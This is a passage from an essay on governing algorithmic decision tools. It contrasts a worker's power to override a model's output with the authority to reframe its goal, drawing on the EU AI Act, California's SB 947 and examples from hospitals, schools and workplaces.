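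Green's argument is most persuasive when an agency uses human oversight to justify a doubtful tool. It is a poor reason to take away a worker's power to override a tool already in use, since she would then have to carry out even the errors she noticed. Public review doesn't guarantee a sound decision either. In Boston, the families who stood to lose from the new school times were much easier to hear than those who stood to gain.

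### Who may change the goal

A worker may have full authority to override a recommendation but none to reframe the problem, often for good reason. A hotline screener who dislikes a county's priorities should not be able to replace them with her own, and a judge may not consider aims that the law on bail excludes. The decision to reframe belongs to whoever is responsible for the goal, such as a hospital's board, a county's elected leaders or a legislature. Even a regulator may have to ask someone else to change the goal. Ofqual could not have abandoned the aim of holding England's grades steady on its own, because the government had set it.

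When an organisation buys its model, the supplier also helps determine how it may be used. The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends. According to Osborne Clarke's text, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions when using a high-risk system, and if it substantially modifies the system, it legally becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. Changing the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed can count as a substantial modification.

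Not every reframing would count as a substantial modification. A hospital might change a model's target from spending to illness and still use it to choose patients for extra care, so the purpose could stay the same. The change would then be a substantial modification only if the provider had not planned for it and it affected the system's compliance with the Act. But a hospital that isn't sure whether its change qualifies may prefer to leave the target alone or ask the supplier to change it.

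Both laws therefore deal more with overriding than with reframing. Article 14 lists the power to reverse an output, and SB 947 requires an employer to discard any output its reviewer rejects. Neither gives someone who spots a misframed problem the right to have it reconsidered. The closest provisions are the AI Act's assessment before first use and its duty to report risks and suspend a system. A reviewer in California could call a warehouse's productivity score "misleading" because it ignores the hours an employee spent training newcomers. The employer then couldn't use that output, but the score would still ignore the hours the next employee spends training newcomers.

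The most likely explanation is practical. An override concerns one decision about one person, so a legislator can write the same rule for a bank and a school, and an inspector can check whether someone had the power to override. Goals are harder to regulate this way because they differ between services and choosing them is often a political matter. The AI Act also resembles product-safety law, under which the manufacturer is responsible for the design and the user is supposed to follow the instructions.

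An organisation can fill the gap with its own rules. It can name a person responsible for each model's goal, require that person to answer objections in writing by a set date, and give someone the power to suspend the model in the meantime. Its contract should also require the supplier to explain the model's target and change it on request, because a hospital's board cannot reframe a problem if only the supplier can alter the model. Staff who raise objections need the same protection as staff who override recommendations. A case manager with a 1% target is unlikely to report that the projection measures the wrong thing if she must report it to the person who set her target.
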